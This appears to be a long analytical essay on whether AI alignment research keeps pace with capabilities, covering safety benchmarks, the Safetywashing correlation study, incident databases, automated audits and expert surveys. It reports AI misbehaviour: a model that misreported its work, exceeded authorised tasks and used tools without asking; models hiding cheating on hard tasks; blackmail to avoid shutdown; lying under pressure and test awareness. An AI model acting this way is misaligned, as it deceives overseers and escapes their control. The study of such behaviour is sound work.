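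AILuminate, a newer benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, covers 12 types of hazard and gives one of five grades, from "Poor" to "Excellent". On ordinary prompts, leading models earn "Good" or "Very Good". When testers tried to get around the safeguards with adversarial prompts, nearly every system did worse, and some fell by a full grade or more. So scores from ordinary prompts overstate how safe a model is when somebody is trying to misuse it. The results can't show a trend, because the version with adversarial prompts is a beta release that identifies models only by number, and outsiders can't follow one company's models over time. The grades are also ordinal, so nobody can say how many ECI points a step from "Good" to "Very Good" is worth.

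### Points, failures and log-odds

Even with perfect data, a comparison of gains would depend on how they are expressed. Suppose that in one year a capability score rises from 50 to 75 percent and a safety score from 90 to 99 percent.

| Way of expressing the gain | Capability | Safety | Larger gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 25 | 9 | Capability |
| Reduction in failures | Twofold | Tenfold | Safety |
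| Increase in log-odds | 1.1 | 2.4 | Safety |

Expressing the gain in percentage points is useful when every extra success is worth about the same, as when a company wants to know how many more tasks it can automate. Failure rates are more useful when failures cause harm. For example, a tenfold difference in airline crash rates would barely change the percentage of flights that land safely.

A gain in log-odds depends on the slope of the test, so log-odds are not a neutral choice, even though they treat successes and failures symmetrically and the ECI uses them too. At 14 ECI points a year, a model's log-odds rise by 2.9 on ARC-AGI but only 1.1 on WeirdML for the same progress in capability. The safety score's lead of 2.4 to 1.1 in the example could therefore come entirely from a steeper test. Ruling that out would require putting the safety test and the capability test on a shared scale,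 and nobody has a common unit for doing so.

Higher use can also outweigh a lower failure rate. A system that behaves unsafely in 10 percent of 1,000 tasks fails 100 times. If the rate drops to 1 percent while use grows twentyfold, it fails 200 times. The total falls only if the failure rate shrinks by a larger factor than use grows.

Longer tasks have a similar effect. Let $q$ be the chance that a system misbehaves at any one step, and suppose that the steps are independent. The chance of at least one failure in a task of $n$ steps is

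$$1 - (1-q)^n.$$

The chance of at least one failure is 65 percent when $q$ is 10 percent and the task has ten steps, and 63 percent when $q$ is 1 percent and the task has a hundred steps. A tenfold reduction in failures per step therefore barely lowers the chance of failure per task if developers also give their systems tasks ten times as long. Failures can also do more harm as systems gain access to money, code and infrastructure. Effects like these could explain the pattern that *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* describes, in which models comply better with their written specifications but still fall short of what the higher stakes require.

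### Recorded incidents

Incident counts record harm in the world, so in principle they should capture the effects of wider use that a benchmark misses. The AI Incident Database, whose editors review reports of AI systems causing or nearly causing harm, recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, an increase of 55 percent. The yearly number had stayed below 100 until 2022. The OECD's automated monitor, which searches news in many languages, finds far more, with 435 incidents in January 2026 alone.

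These increases don't show that AI systems became less safe per use. If use grew by more than 55 percent in 2025, incidents per use went down. The counts also depend on media attention, and the database leans towards English-language media and prominent cases. In a survey of businesses by the AI Index and McKinsey, the share of organisations that reported an AI incident was 8 percent in both 2024 and 2025, but the share of those organisations with three to five incidents rose from 30 to 50 percent. The survey left out China and relied on companies to report their own problems.

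Many incidents also have little to do with alignment. Stanford HAI describes three cases from 2025. In two, fraudsters used AI to impersonate a Chinese actor and to clone a bankrupt retailer's website. The AI tools did what their users wanted, so better alignment with users would not have helped. In the third, xAI's chatbot Grok produced antisemitic text and praised Hitler shortly after an update in which the company deliberately relaxed its safety filters. Incident counts are therefore a poor measure of how fast alignment research is moving, though they are a reasonable measure of how much trouble AI causes.

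### Tests of successive models

A single developer could produce a better series for alignment by running the same misalignment test on each new model. Automated audits make this practical. AEI, an American think tank, describes Petri, a system in which an auditor model puts a target model through realistic conversations and tries to elicit deception, sabotage, flattery and other bad behaviour. A separate judge model scores the result. Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, said of such auditors that "for the first time we have an alignment metric to hill-climb on".

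Such a series shows a trend only if the test stays the same. A stronger auditor will find more faults in an equally well-behaved model, and a stricter judge will give it a lower score. Developers have good reasons to change both, because old scenarios become too easy for new models, but they then need to run the new test on the old models too. The choice of models also matters. On a leaderboard for hallucinations, meaning false statements that a model presents as fact, the top models had error rates of 1.3 to 2.9 percent in one AI Index and 1.8 to 5.4 percent in the next. The two lists contained different models, so the higher rates in the second don't show that models got worse.

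Once a company trains its models to score well on an audit (hill-climbing), the score partly reflects that training, just as capability scores can reflect training for benchmarks. Some models also recognise when they are being tested, which makes good scores harder to trust.

Successive models don't always improve. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai's *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026) reports that internal tests found more deceptive behaviour in the model than in its predecessor. It sometimes misreported what it had done and went beyond the tasks it was authorised to do. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* adds that it used external tools and services without asking. However, the model had largely overcome its predecessors'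 "laziness", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. A model that works harder to finish a task may also be more willing to overstep its limits, and Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, spoke of a trade-off.

The press reports give the direction of the change but not its size, so the case can't provide a rate. It does show that alignment can get worse from one model to the next at a company that is trying to improve it, and that the tests caught the problem before release. OpenAI plans to keep the base model and train it further with rewards for the correct behaviour, which suggests the company thinks more training can fix the fault.

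The decision also shows a bias in any series of released models. If companies hold back models that do badly on alignment tests, the public record will look smoother than the research behind it. A fair series would include the models that companies trained but did not release.

### Barnett's argument

Matthew Barnett argued, as Matuschak recorded in July 2023, that if alignment lagged behind capabilities, each new model should look more misaligned than the last. This works better against the strong claim that more capable models are harder to align and alignment methods are falling behind what they require, since bad behaviour should then be getting more common. It doesn't address the weaker claim that alignment is improving, but more slowly than capabilities.

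Whether misbehavior is getting more common depends on the tasks being measured. On fixed tests such as HELM Safety, models from 2024 and 2025 generally do better than those from 2023, which fits Barnett's argument. But Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes models that make sloppy or incomplete work look good, mostly on large tasks and tasks that software can't easily check. On very difficult, long-running tasks, the models quite often cheat and don't mention it. This account is based on one researcher's experience and has no failure rates for older models, but it points to a flaw in Barnett's argument. Older models couldn't attempt many of these tasks, so they had no opportunity to cheat on them. A model can behave better than its predecessor on every task that both can do and still cause more trouble on the tasks that only it can attempt.

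AEI makes a commercial case for optimism like Barnett's. It argues that competition has been a race towards more alignment, because the pressure to release new models gives companies strong reasons to build better alignment tools. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra fits this view, since a model that ignores its instructions is a bad product. But customers can only penalize companies for faults they notice. If Redwood Research is right that models often hide their shortcuts, competition gives companies much less reason to fix that kind of fault.

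Another reply is that current models behave fairly well, but that this is little evidence of how future ones will behave. Hubinger, who posts as evhub, thinks researchers have already encountered the problem of inner alignment, where training gives a model different goals from the ones its developers intended, but not yet the reasons to expect that problem to be hard. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects problems to be especially likely when AI systems become more powerful than humans, because they will have many more possible actions, including ways to deceive people. If he is right, a long run of improving scores from weaker models could end abruptly. This reply is hard to test in advance, which is a weakness, but Barnett's argument has a similar one, since he assumes that a growing lag would show up gradually, in models that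 people have already seen.

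## Whether safety benchmarks measure something other than capability

A safety score can rise because developers made a model safer, or only because they made it more capable. A model that knows more will give fewer false answers, even if nobody has worked on its honesty. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how closely safety benchmarks track capability. The title is their term for presenting gains in capability as gains in safety. The language models they tested date from 2023 and 2024 and are far weaker than today's, so the paper's numbers are out of date, but its method is still useful.

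### How the study worked

The researchers started with a table of scores, with a row for each of 26 open chat models, such as Llama 3 and Mixtral, and a column for each of 12 capability benchmarks, which covered mathematics, medical questions, common sense and more. They rescaled every column to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no benchmark counted for more just because its scores were more spread out.

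They then ran a principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the columns on which the models differ most. If $z_{ij}$ is model $i$'s rescaled score on benchmark $j$ and $w_j$ is the weight of that benchmark, the model's capability score is

$$c_i = \sum_{j=1}^{12} w_j z_{ij}.$$

This weighted sum, the capabilities component, explained 70.8 percent of the variation in the chat models' scores. If scores on the 12 benchmarks were uncorrelated, the figure would be close to 8 percent (one twelfth) in a large sample of models. In a separate analysis of 27 base models, which are trained to predict text but not to act as assistants, the component explained 78.3 percent.

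Finally, the researchers collected the same models' scores on safety benchmarks, reversing the scale where necessary so that higher always meant safer. For each benchmark, they calculated the Spearman correlation with the capability score, which compares only how the two scores rank the models. A correlation of 100 percent means the rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −100 percent means one is the reverse of the other. They then repeated the calculation with training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, in place of the capability score. This is a useful check because compute doesn't depend on which capability benchmarks the researchers picked.

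The 12 capability benchmarks correlated with each other at 67.5 percent on average, which is the reference for a high correlation. Correlations below 40 percent count as low.

### What tracked capability

The table gives the results for chat models, rounded to whole percentages.

| Type | Benchmark | Correlation with capability | Correlation with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human preferences | MT-Bench | 79 | 80 |
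| | Chatbot Arena | 62 | 62 |
| Moral knowledge | ETHICS | 82 | 82 |
| Avoiding misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81 | 83 |
| Scalable oversight | GPQA | 78 | 77 |
| | QuALITY | 89 | 92 |
| Fixed sets of tricky text | ANLI | 82 | 86 |
| | AdvGLUE | 66 | 69 |
| | AdvGLUE++ | 46 | 49 |
| Bias | Discrim-Eval | 33 | 34 |
| | CrowS-Pairs | 29 | 3 |
| | BBQ Ambiguous | −37 | −18 |
| Calibration | RMS calibration error | 20 | not given |
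| Resisting jailbreaks | GCG | −28 | −9 |
| | Human-written | −31 | −15 |
| | TAP | −43 | −23 |
| Conduct in text games | MACHIAVELLI | −50 | −32 |
| Avoiding flattery | Sycophancy | −67 | −67 |
| Lacking weapons knowledge | WMDP, biology | −88 | −91 |

Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined correlate highly with capability. Nine of the 19 benchmarks in the table are above their 40 percent threshold for a high correlation.

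The "around half" figure applies to the benchmarks they selected, and some of those choices are debatable. GPQA and QuALITY, for example, are sets of hard questions that researchers use in experiments on scalable oversight. Those experiments test the supervision, not the model's raw score on the questions, so it's not surprising that the raw score tracks capability.

The choice of metric can matter as much as the topic. Calibration means that a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. The RMS calibration error measures the mismatch directly, and it had a correlation of only 20 percent with the models' accuracy. The Brier score, another common measure, had a correlation of 96 percent with accuracy. If a model states confidence $c$ and is right with probability $p$, its expected Brier score is

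$$(p-c)^2 + p(1-p),$$

where lower is better. The first term is calibration error, but the second shrinks as a model gets more accurate. A model that is right 60 percent of the time and always says "60 percent" scores 0.24, and one that is right 90 percent of the time and says "90 percent" scores 0.09. Both are perfectly calibrated.

A safety score that has a strong negative correlation with capability also isn't independent of it. WMDP tests for knowledge that could help someone build weapons, and a model gets a higher safety score for knowing less. That score's correlation with capability is −88 percent, about as strong as QuALITY's 89 percent.

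### The preprint and the conference version

The figures above come from the preprint. In the NeurIPS conference version, Ren and colleagues used 22 chat models, 24 base models and 14 capability benchmarks, and the capabilities component explained 71 and 72 percent of the variation. One of those capability benchmarks is GPQA, which they treated as a safety benchmark in the preprint.

Most results that appear in both the preprint and the conference version are close. In the conference version, for instance, the correlation is 83 percent for TruthfulQA and −73 percent for sycophancy. But the two versions report opposite signs for MACHIAVELLI, which measures power-seeking and ethical violations in text adventure games. The conference version reports correlations of 46 to 55 percent and concludes that power-seeking falls with scale, while the preprint reports −46 to −53 percent. Since the sizes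 nearly match, a sign error in one version seems more likely than a real difference, and it is unclear from the study whether more capable models sought more power. BBQ Ambiguous also changes sign, from −37 percent in the preprint to 29 percent in the conference version.

### What this does to a comparison of rates

Suppose that companies release three models one year and three the next, with these invented scores:

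| Model | Year | Capability | Safety | Safety predicted from capability | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 20 | 51 | 50 | +1 |
| B | 1 | 30 | 54 | 55 | −1 |
| C | 1 | 40 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| D | 2 | 40 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| E | 2 | 50 | 64 | 65 | −1 |
| F | 2 | 60 | 71 | 70 | +1 |

Average safety rises from 55 to 65, but the gain disappears once capability is held fixed. The straight line that best fits the six models is 40 plus half the capability score, and the differences from that line average zero in both years. Models C and D, which are a year apart, are equally capable and equally safe.

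In general, write a safety score as $S = a + bC + R$, where $C$ is capability and $R$ is whatever capability doesn't predict. The change over a year is then

$$\Delta S = b\,\Delta C + \Delta R.$$

If $R$ stays flat, the safety score changes at exactly $b$ times the rate of the capability score. This ratio depends on how the two tests award points and doesn't measure what alignment research added. In the example, $b$ is one half, so safety would appear to progress half as fast as capabilities. On a safety test with $b$ above one, it would appear to progress faster than capabilities. On a test like WMDP, where $b$ is negative, safety would appear to get worse whenever capability rose.

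But a high correlation doesn't prove that research added nothing. Suppose researchers find a method that adds 5 points to every model in the second year, so that D, E and F score 65, 69 and 76. A third of the 15-point rise now comes from research, but the rank correlation between safety and capability only falls from 100 to 99 percent. If we adjusted for capability by fitting a new line through all six models, we would also understate the contribution of research. We would attribute 13 of the 15 points to capability, because the method arrived just as capability rose. Comparing C with D, or applying each year's methods to the same base model, would give the correct figure of 5 points.

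Ren and colleagues doubt that a norm of holding the model fixed would prevent safetywashing, because developers ignore such norms. Their example is that Google DeepMind reported results on BBQ Disambiguated, which has a 77 percent correlation with capability, as a safety metric, although the benchmark's creators included it only as a comparison for the ambiguous questions. This is a good argument about what companies will advertise, but a researcher who wants to measure the contribution of alignment methods can still hold the model fixed.

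Not every safety trend follows capability closely. HELM Safety scores barely moved while the same companies' capability scores on the ECI rose by more than 16 points.

### Whether gains from scale count as alignment progress

One objection to the study is that a safety gain is real regardless of what produced it. Someone who asks a chatbot about a drug dose is better off with a correct answer, whether it came from alignment research or from a larger model. Ren and colleagues largely agree. In the conference version, they call a high correlation between a meaningful safety metric and capability "a good outcome", because scaling may then solve much of the problem.

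Such gains count as alignment progress when measuring how well AI systems behave, but not when measuring what alignment research has contributed. People who think alignment is keeping up with capabilities because models now avoid common misconceptions may be right about the models even if alignment research has made no progress.

This is only partly reassuring, because scaling also makes models more knowledgeable about weapons, so a gain on one benchmark doesn't mean that total risk has fallen. Scores can also improve with scale on a benchmark that doesn't cover the risks people fear. MT-Bench, for example, consists of 80 conversations that a language model grades for quality, and a model that was only pretending to share its developers' goals could do very well on it.

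Another objection is that a correlation across models doesn't show what caused the gain. Companies that can afford large models can also afford more safety training, which could produce a correlation between compute and safety even if scale itself had no effect on safety. Base models, which haven't had that training, allow a partial test. Their scores still correlated with capability, at 70 percent on TruthfulQA, 70 on ETHICS and 64 on MT-Bench. Safety training therefore can't explain most of the pattern on these benchmarks.

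One part of CyberSecEval 2 tests whether models refuse to help with cyberattacks. The correlation between capability and scores on this test was −20 percent for base models and 40 percent for chat models, which suggests that training as an assistant turned capability from a slight disadvantage into an advantage. A rising correlation can therefore mean that alignment research is working. The comparison with base models is essential because the correlation alone doesn't show whether a test just measures capability or measures a safety property that researchers have managed to tie to capability.

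### What a low correlation can hide

A low correlation with capability doesn't show that a benchmark measures something else, because random scores would also be uncorrelated with capability. Ren and colleagues accept that a low correlation may reflect a flawed dataset. Their sample is also too small to estimate the low correlations precisely. Even if their 26 models were independent, a measured correlation of 30 percent would be compatible with a true value from about −10 to 60 percent. The uncertainty is larger than that because eight of the models belong to one family, Qwen 1.5. The correlations near 80 percent are much more reliable.

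Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, give a concrete case of a low correlation that means little. They audited four safety benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that act through tools, on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In R-Judge, one of the four, a model reads records of what agents did and labels each record safe or unsafe. The same answers can be scored in several ways, and the correlation with MMLU, a test of general knowledge, depends heavily on which one is used:

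| R-Judge score | What it rewards | Correlation with MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | Finding unsafe records without too many false alarms | 76 |
| Balanced accuracy | Getting both kinds of record right | 71 |
| Specificity | Recognising safe records | 16 |

Specificity looks best by the standard of low correlation with capability, but a model could get a perfect specificity score by calling every record safe. F1, the official score, rewards models for calling too many records unsafe. A model that calls every record unsafe gets an F1 of 0.69, which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models with valid results, even though those five can tell safe and unsafe records apart to some degree.

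A model can also score as safe because it lacks skill. AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks, counts a failed attempt as safe. Of 18 models, Llama 3.1 8B scored as the safest, and it had one of the lowest scores on GPQA. Some of its safety score may reflect inability to do the tasks, so a more capable successor could score as less safe without being more likely to attempt them.

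Wang and colleagues also nearly mistook a small-sample correlation for a trade-off. The correlation between R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm safety was −64 percent across seven models, but 2 percent across 18.

### Which problems to work on

Ren and colleagues argue that safety researchers should concentrate on problems that greater capability alone won't solve. They call the aim differential safety progress, meaning improvements in safety beyond what ordinary gains in capability would bring. They want designers of new safety benchmarks to report each benchmark's correlation with capability and to look for properties where that correlation is low. By contrast, they want new training methods to make safety rise with capability, so that the problem shrinks as models improve and researchers can move on.

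Focusing safety research on properties that don't improve with capability is a sensible way to divide limited effort, but it assumes that correlations found in today's models will hold in future ones. On TruthfulQA, larger models at first did worse because they repeated more human misconceptions, but still larger models did better. Researchers who followed this rule early would have worked on a problem that scale was about to reduce. Neglecting a property because it has improved with scale so far would be a more dangerous mistake, since that property could stop improving in systems more capable than their overseers.

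### Newer models

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) separate accuracy (whether a model's beliefs are true) from honesty (whether it says what it believes), which earlier truthfulness tests had mixed together. They first give a model a task that gives it a reason to misstate a fact, such as the American poverty rate in 2020. They then ask it several neutral questions about the same fact and treat a consistent answer as its belief. If what it said in the task contradicts that belief, they count it as a lie.

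Across 27 models, training compute correlated positively with accuracy (87 percent) and negatively with honesty (−60 percent). Among the ten models whose lying rates the paper lists, Grok 2 lied most often, in 63 percent of cases, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet least often, in 27 percent.

The negative figure for honesty may exaggerate the problem. If a model answers the neutral questions inconsistently, the researchers record no belief and therefore no lie, so a weak model can score as honest partly because its answers are inconsistent. The study also isn't an independent check on *Safetywashing*, since Richard Ren led both and they share several other authors.

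Other groups have found similarly weak links between capability and good behaviour. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how inclined AI agents are to act dangerously in areas such as cybersecurity, reports a correlation of only about 10 percent between general model quality and safety. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the best models overall and among the worst on safety. In the audit by Wang and colleagues, a combined MMLU and GPQA score had a correlation of −44 percent with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios across 21 models, and −16 percent across a larger set of 40. For resisting jailbreaks, the correlation was 8 percent in the smaller set and 34 percent in the larger one. Neither change between the sets is large enough to rule out chance.

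The broad pattern from 2024 has therefore held up in models from 2025. Scores on tests of whether a model can recognise something, such as a moral principle or an unsafe action, tend to correlate with capability, while scores on tests of what it does under pressure mostly don't. It is uncertain whether this is still true of the much stronger models of 2026, because these studies mainly tested older ones.

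Wang and colleagues also provide the best evidence that some safety benchmarks measure more than capability. Amazon's Nova Pro and Mistral Large had similar GPQA scores, 47 and 44 percent, but their AgentHarm safety scores were 0.75 and 0.24. After adjustment for MMLU and GPQA, AgentHarm safety still had a correlation of 72 percent with resistance to jailbreaks on a separate test, though the plausible range is wide, from 17 to 97 percent. Both tests measure willingness to comply with harmful requests, so the correlation is only weak evidence about safety in general. Models from different developers also differed in safety after adjustment for capability. Either better alignment methods or stricter company policies about what a model should refuse could explain that difference.

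## Expert judgment

Alignment researchers may have a good sense of how their field is progressing even if they can't quantify it, so several groups have surveyed researchers directly. The answers are easy to collect, but most surveys don't ask about the relative speed of the two fields, which makes the results hard to interpret.

### The AE Studio survey

The survey closest to the question comes from AE Studio, a for-profit company that does alignment research. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) describes the results. About 125 alignment researchers rated statements on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", including the statement that current alignment research is on track to solve alignment before artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives. Respondents generally disagreed with it, and the most common answer was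 "somewhat disagree". AE Studio published the anonymised answers with the code for its *alignment survey dashboard*, so outsiders can check the full distribution.

AE Studio now claims on its website that under 10 percent of researchers in the field expect current methods to succeed before AGI arrives. The website gives no source or date. If the figure comes from the 2024 survey, the opinions predate the first reasoning models and should not be treated as current.

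AE Studio recruited almost all respondents through posts on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk. A commenter on AE Studio's longer write-up, *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, had abandoned the survey because of its length and expected that those who finished were mostly junior. AE Studio replied that about 80 percent of the sample had funding for their work, about 75 percent had done that work for more than a year, and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research had taken part. This is good evidence that the respondents were real alignment researchers, but not that they were typical, since researchers who read LessWrong may well be more worried than those who don't.

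AE Studio also had a stake in the result. It works on neglected approaches to alignment, and it concluded from the survey that the field should pursue more of them. Berg and colleagues are open about this interest. It is a better reason to distrust their conclusion than to distrust the survey answers. A field can be off track because it has too few people or because AGI is coming soon, and new approaches would not necessarily fix either problem.

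The respondents were more hopeful about making significant progress before AGI than they expected their colleagues to be. A researcher can expect significant progress and still expect it to fall short of a solution, so whether the field looks optimistic can depend on a survey's wording. In free-text answers, some respondents worried that the field had no objective measures of research impact.

Nobody seems to have repeated the question since. The closest match is a 2026 poll by CaML, an organisation that wants AI systems to have compassion for all sentient beings. In *What is the alignment community thinking*, only 3 of 73 respondents agreed that research on s-risks, meaning risks of suffering on a vast scale, was making good progress and on track. S-risks are a small part of the field, so this result doesn't update the 2024 one. One respondent wrote that the answer "depends a lot on how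 good progress is defined".

### Three judgments in one question

Whether alignment research is "on track" is a question about arrival, and answering it takes three separate judgments. Let $W$ be the amount of work left before alignment is solved, $v$ the amount that researchers complete per year, and $T$ the number of years until AGI. Alignment is on track if

$$\frac{W}{v} < T.$$

$W$ and $v$ must be in the same unit, but any unit works because it cancels, leaving a number of years. People can therefore answer the question without a unit that applies to both fields.

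But the answer can change for reasons that have nothing to do with alignment research. These numbers are invented:

| Situation | Work left | Pace per year | Years needed | Years to AGI | On track? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 1 | 10 | 12 | Yes |
| AGI looks closer | 10 | 1 | 10 | 6 | No |
| AGI looks closer and research doubles its pace | 10 | 2 | 5 | 6 | Yes |
| Alignment looks harder | 20 | 1 | 20 | 12 | No |

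In the second row, the answer flips even though alignment research hasn't changed. In the third, alignment research is twice as fast as at the start, but the answer is the same. Repeating the survey question would therefore not show whether alignment research had sped up, unless the survey also included questions about difficulty and AGI dates.

Most respondents to AE Studio's survey didn't expect AGI within five years, so their pessimism about alignment can't have come mainly from a belief that AGI was about to arrive. They must have thought the problem was very hard, the field was slow, or both.

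People's forecasts of when AGI will arrive seem to influence their views on alignment. In a February 2026 survey, 59 people at a meeting of AI safety leaders gave a median date of 2033 for an even chance of AGI. Those who expected it by 2032 leaned towards spending more on preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, and those who expected it later leaned towards spending less. The question was about budgets, but opinions about whether alignment research is on track could easily split the same way.

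Experts' answers also depend on how they define AGI. A commenter on CaML's *Community polls on alignment controversies II* could see a "post-AGI" world as already here or as never coming, depending on the definition. Two researchers who agree about everything in alignment could give opposite answers because they have different deadlines in mind.

Experts also revise their estimates of how difficult alignment is. Transformer reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent. He holds the lower estimate even if alignment makes no further progress, so it can't depend on how fast the field moves in future. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who quit his AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work, thinks alignment is easier than expected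 because developers can fail many times and learn from their mistakes. If they are right, $W$ is smaller than people feared, but that is little evidence about $v$.

### Leike's case for optimism

Jan Leike of Anthropic gives unusually specific reasons for optimism in *Alignment is not solved*, a 2026 post whose subtitle adds that alignment increasingly looks solvable. He had been worried earlier because several of the first models trained with heavy reinforcement learning cheated on programming tests or deceived evaluators. He wrote an internal memo about this in 2025, which by his own account didn't age well.

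His main evidence comes from automated audits like Petri. On these audits, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much better aligned than the models Anthropic had released in May. Opus 4.5 improved on it in November, and models from OpenAI and Google got better around the same time.

Leike also argues that simple fixes work. Anthropic added training data to stop "agentic misalignment", such as blackmailing people to avoid a shutdown, and from Sonnet 4.5 onwards the behaviour fell to almost zero in its tests. He doubts that models merely learned to recognise the tests. When Anthropic removed a dataset that had made Opus 4.5 more aware of being tested, the final model was less aware and less misaligned. He doesn't claim to know whether this holds for other companies' models.

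Leike is much less satisfied with progress on "hard fuzzy tasks", which are difficult and have no reliable way to grade the answers. Anthropic's scalable oversight research focused on them for much of 2025 and made little progress, while another part of the company's alignment work moved quickly. An average of the two would be a poor guide to either, and the slow part may be the one that matters most for superintelligence. He describes current work as alignment "on easy mode", because people can still read and understand what the models produce.

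His plan for the hard part is for researchers to build an AI system that is about as good as they are at alignment research and that they have good reason to trust. That system would then work out how to align a superintelligence, and people could still check its work.

A commenter on the post doubts that the checking would be good enough. Human science corrects itself partly because different groups make different mistakes, but copies of one model, or closely related models, would tend to make the same ones. All research also involves many small judgments, down to which results to plot, so people couldn't check every one. This is a serious problem for Leike's plan. He suggests asking models to replicate the most interesting results many times, but this would catch random errors and could easily miss errors that all the copies share.

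The Transformer article "No, alignment isn't solved" quotes Leike in support of its claim, though the headline looks like a rebuttal. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, expresses a similar view in the article. Basic methods of scalable oversight have worked better than he expected, but he thinks a lot will break once models are "qualitatively very superhuman". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, is more concerned about how much safer AI still has to become. He believes that safe AI is possible, but that companies would have to make their systems "millions of times safer" to reduce the risk to the level people accept from nuclear reactors, and that they won't do so without regulation.

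None of these expert judgments compares the speed of alignment progress with the speed of capabilities progress. Leike shows that, on his best measure, the alignment of Anthropic's models improved quickly in 2025, but he cannot say whether it improved more or less than their capabilities did. He is also unsure whether superintelligence will be aligned in time, since he expects AI systems to speed up AI research and worries that this may leave little time for the work. Alignment gains also may not last. Months after Leike wrote, OpenAI's tests found more deception in GPT-6.1 Astra than in its predecessor.

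### The warning that safety research is lagging

Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors were more pessimistic in their 2024 warning. Much of their reasoning appears in an earlier version, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), which gives growth rates for capabilities but a share of publications for safety. It reports that AI chips were becoming 1.4 times more cost-effective each year and training algorithms 2.5 times more efficient, which together made a given amount of training about 3.5 times cheaper per year. It estimates that 1 to 3 percent of AI publications were about safety.

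Comparing one field's growth rate with another's share doesn't show which is progressing faster. A small share can rise quickly, as safety's share did at the main machine-learning conferences. The figures are better evidence for a claim about inputs, that the world puts too little effort into safety. The paper's broader conclusion, that humanity is "not on track" to handle the risks well, is about whether humanity will be ready in time, which depends on governments and companies as well as researchers.

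The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) is milder, describing techniques for managing the risks of general-purpose AI as "nascent" but adding that researchers are making some progress on the techniques' limitations. This suggests that safety is far from its goal, but the report does not say that it is progressing more slowly than capabilities. The report also lists how to reliably measure progress in capabilities among the questions that research would help answer.

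Bengio's remark on the 2026 edition, that safeguards aren't keeping pace with the technology, is closer to a claim about speed. But safeguards can also lag because companies don't use them. In Casper and Mindermann's consensus report, the contributors agree that critical research remains to be done, but they don't call science the main bottleneck.

### What large surveys ask

Surveys of AI researchers in general have larger and less self-selected samples, but their questions are mostly about how much priority safety should get. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), 68 percent of the machine-learning researchers surveyed wanted AI safety to get more priority than it did at the time, up from 47 percent in a similar 2016 survey. The two surveys defined safety differently, which may explain part of the rise.

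Researchers can want safety to have more priority whatever they think of its rate of progress. One might want more safety work because the field is falling behind, and another because it is doing so well that extra money would achieve a lot. Both surveys also asked about priority relative to its level at the time. If safety was receiving more attention by the time of the later survey than in 2016, the later respondents were asking for an increase from a higher starting point.

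AI Impacts ran a much larger survey in 2023, with 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Its questions on alignment, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), began with a summary of Russell's argument that an advanced AI system may do exactly what people ask for and not what they want. After the summary, 54 percent called this problem very important or among the most important in the field, and 57 percent thought it harder than other problems in AI. But respondents generally didn't think it more valuable to work on today than other problems.

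The 57 percent figure doesn't establish a lag, because difficulty alone doesn't determine speed. Research on a hard problem can advance faster than research on an easy one if many more good people work on the hard one. The answer about value is also ambiguous. Respondents may have thought that the field already had enough people, that it was too early for useful work, or that the problem was too hard for extra effort to help, and these reasons have different implications for a lag.

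Some surveys come closer to asking whether safety research is sufficient. In *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*, an older survey of technical safety and strategy researchers, the median respondent gave a 20 percent chance that too little technical safety research would make the future drastically worse than it could have been. This estimate is about whether there will be enough research in the end, so researchers could give the same answer whether the field was speeding up or slowing down.

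### Comparing results in pairs

A survey could get closer to the question by asking about specific results. In 2018, Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen studied whether science was slowing down by showing scientists pairs of Nobel-winning discoveries and asking which mattered more. They could then score each decade by how often scientists chose its discoveries. This required no unit of importance, because the scientists only had to compare one discovery with another.

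For AI, a panel in each field could pick the ten leading results of each year, and judges could then compare random pairs. Pairs from the same field would show whether that field's best results were becoming more or less important. Pairs with one alignment result and one capabilities result would put both fields on a single scale.

A standard model for such data gives each result $i$ a score $s_i$ and assumes that the chance of result $i$ beating result $j$ is

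$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}}.$$

This is the same curve that Epoch AI uses for its capabilities index, with a second result in place of a benchmark. Researchers can test its predictions. Suppose A beats B in 75 percent of comparisons, which is odds of 3 to 1, and B beats C equally often. A should then beat C at odds of 9 to 1, or 90 percent of the time. If A beats C only 55 percent of the time, a single scale doesn't fit, and the judges probably mean different things by "mattered more" in different pairs.

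Even a good fit would leave the size of the difference unknown, because the scores reflect how reliably judges can tell two results apart. Anyone with a ruler will pick a 101-centimetre plank over a 100-centimetre one as the longer one every time, though the difference is only 1 percent. If judges chose the capabilities result in 90 percent of the mixed pairs, they would think capabilities results mattered more, but that could mean slightly more or vastly more. The method also leaves out quantity, since a field with fifty strong results in a year could have a top ten just as strong as that of a field with only ten.

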